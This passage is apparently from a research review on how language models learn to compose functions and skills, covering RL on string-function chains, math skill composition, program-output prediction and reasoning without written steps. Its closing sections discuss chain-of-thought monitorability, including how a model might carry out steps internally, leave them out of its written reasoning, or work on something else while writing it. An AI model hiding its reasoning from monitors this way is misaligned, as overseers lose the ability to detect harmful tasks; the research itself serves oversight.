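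Other errors do suggest that the models have trouble with the procedure itself. As procedures went from shortest to longest, the share of outputs with a readable answer fell by 25 percentage points, and the models more often wrote fewer steps than the procedure contained. Accuracy fell by 24 points when a step could use results from up to seven steps back, which chains of bijections never require. Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier models, so their figures are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

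### Composition through reinforcement learning

Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 by imitation alone. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning on chains of string functions and found that this training can teach a model to compose functions it can already apply one at a time. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), Shin, Chen and colleagues adapted this setup to study cases where the model almost never gets a chain right by chance.

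The experiment used 21 string functions. It excluded functions from the original set that duplicated another or left most strings unchanged, because these would make different compositions equivalent. A six-layer transformer first trained on 200,000 chains of one function and 200,000 chains of two, with every intermediate output written out. The training covered all 441 ordered pairs of functions. The network then had to learn chains of five. In one of these, "bnqi" becomes "binq", "elqt", "hotw", "hOtW" and finally "WhOt".

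With reinforcement learning alone, the network never produced a correct chain of five functions, so it never received a reward. The researchers then gave the network one function at a time, using each output as the next input, and joined the five outputs into a training example. After brief fine-tuning on these examples, reinforcement learning steadily improved accuracy. Only 77 percent of the examples were correct, which corresponds to about 95 percent accuracy per step if errors are independent.

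The network could therefore apply the individual functions quite reliably before it could do a chain of five. Length is again the likely cause of the failure, which missing lookups and missing pairs of neighbors don't explain. The network didn't even have to find the next function, because a separate program supplied it at each step in both methods.

In *Select and Improve* (2026), each problem combines several calculations in finite-field arithmetic, which uses a finite set of numbers. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts worked well if the model's earlier fine-tuning had included two-part problems. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do the individual parts. The paper notes that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues. All three findings are compatible with the idea that reinforcement learning needs some successful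 attempts to start from. How often a model succeeds before reinforcement learning depends on the functions, the length of the chains and its earlier training data.

Training on single skills often isn't enough in mathematics either. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning on pairs of mathematical skills separately. Accuracy on the separate skills was often above 69 percent, but the models rarely solved problems that required both. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead joined two existing problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. Models trained with these pairs did much better on chains of three problems:

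| Model size (weights) | Without joined problems | With pairs of joined problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

This resembles the behavior of the small networks that learned every function individually but did poorly on long chains until training included a few ordinary chains. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

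The structure of a calculation matters as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The models generalized to more numbers and to unseen arrangements of the operations. They learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones, and expressions with most of the operations nested on the right remained difficult. A simple chain of functions doesn't vary in structure this way.

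In a pretrained model, Shin and colleagues also found an effect resembling module coverage. They trained Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion weights, to write Bash pipelines, in which each command processes the output of the one before. They trained it on all 119 commands individually, but 30 never appeared in the training pipelines. The model got 88 percent of test pipelines right when all their commands had appeared in training pipelines, 73 percent when one had not, and 46 percent when none had.

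The 46 percent is far above chance, whereas small networks in the parity task of Abedsoltan and colleagues were at chance when a secret position appeared at an unfamiliar step. Qwen had probably seen many pipelines during pretraining, some perhaps with the same commands. Writing a pipeline is also easier than working out its result, since the model only has to put the commands in the right order.

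### Predicting the output of a program

Besides checking Gemma, Pruthi and colleagues looked for composition equivalence in a more realistic task. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, includes a test in which a model reads a program and an input and predicts the output. Many of the programs are different solutions to the same problem, so they compute the same function in different ways. The researchers treated the solutions to each problem as an equivalence class and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict outputs.

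The experiment used nine problems with six solutions each. In separate runs, the fine-tuning data could include four of the six solutions to none of the problems, five of them, or all nine. Every run used 100,000 training examples. Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially when training included other solutions to the same problem, and only slightly when it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change this result, so the model wasn't just connecting a name with its usual outputs.

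The effect varied between problems. For one function, "distanceTraveled", accuracy was negligible unless the training data included other solutions. For another, "minLength", accuracy improved without them. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that other programs in the training data may have had a similar structure under a different name.

This is weaker evidence than the experiments with random bijections, because the programs differ in length, libraries and order of operations, and the researchers couldn't control module coverage. They don't claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement. They also assume that Llama's pretraining didn't include this prediction task, and cite Llama's accuracy before fine-tuning as support. But the programs come from public coding sites, so Llama may already have seen the problems or their solutions.

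A program also differs from a task token in that its text describes the function. To recognize that two solutions with random names do the same thing, a model has to get some information from the code. The improvement could therefore come partly from better reading of the code and partly from reusing a familiar input-output rule. The experiment didn't include a step-by-step comparison, such as another model trained to write out the state of each program line by line.

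### Reasoning without written steps

Newer language models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, link this ability to pretraining. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without written steps. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. In terms of the training loss L defined earlier, for a sequence of T tokens, it is

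exp(L / (T − 1))

A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain about the next token as if it had five equally likely options. Some changes to the architecture also improved reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could instead make models better able to control what their written reasoning contains.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers more evidence for the connection with perplexity. The post also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, is a looped transformer, which would allow it more operations in a row before each token.

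Shin and colleagues found that pretrained models can improve at multi-step questions even when fine-tuning gives them only the final answers. They used Qwen3.5 models with two, four and nine billion weights. Each model produced its own training answers by answering simpler questions in turn, such as who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 and then when George III died. It then trained on the full question with only the last answer, as in the direct format. Accuracy on four-step questions rose while training included only two- and three-step questions.

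The smallest model improved the least, probably because only 45 percent of the answers it generated in the first round were correct, compared with 65 percent for the largest. All three models were given passages containing the relevant facts in the prompt and had already practiced the single steps. Models trained to compose random bijections in the direct format had neither advantage.

These findings are consistent with the failures on bijections, because pretraining on ordinary text supplies much of what helped direct training elsewhere, including operations that appear alone, short combinations of them, and a lot of data. Better pretraining plausibly gives a model more reusable operations inside its layers. The connection with perplexity doesn't prove this, because models with lower perplexity often differ in other ways, such as size.

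The synthetic results therefore suggest that a language model's success at two-step problems without written reasoning should depend on what the steps are. Familiar operations that appear in many combinations should be easier than arbitrary new mappings, especially if training never showed the mappings separately. One could test this by teaching a pretrained model random lookup tables, either one at a time or only as merged pairs, and then asking it to combine pairs it hasn't seen together, without written steps.

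The argument about depth carries over. Unless a shortcut exists, chains beyond some length require written steps or a loop. But the argument doesn't determine that length for a given language model, because the model may combine several familiar operations into one, as when it recalls that 12 × 12 is 144.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) applies this argument to the monitoring of language models. If a model can do little serial reasoning without writing, it has to write out its reasoning to carry out a harmful task that needs many successive steps, and people can look for the task in that text. A model that can do more steps internally might leave them out of the text, or work on something else while writing it. A gap in a current language model's written steps therefore doesn't show that it skipped part of the calculation.
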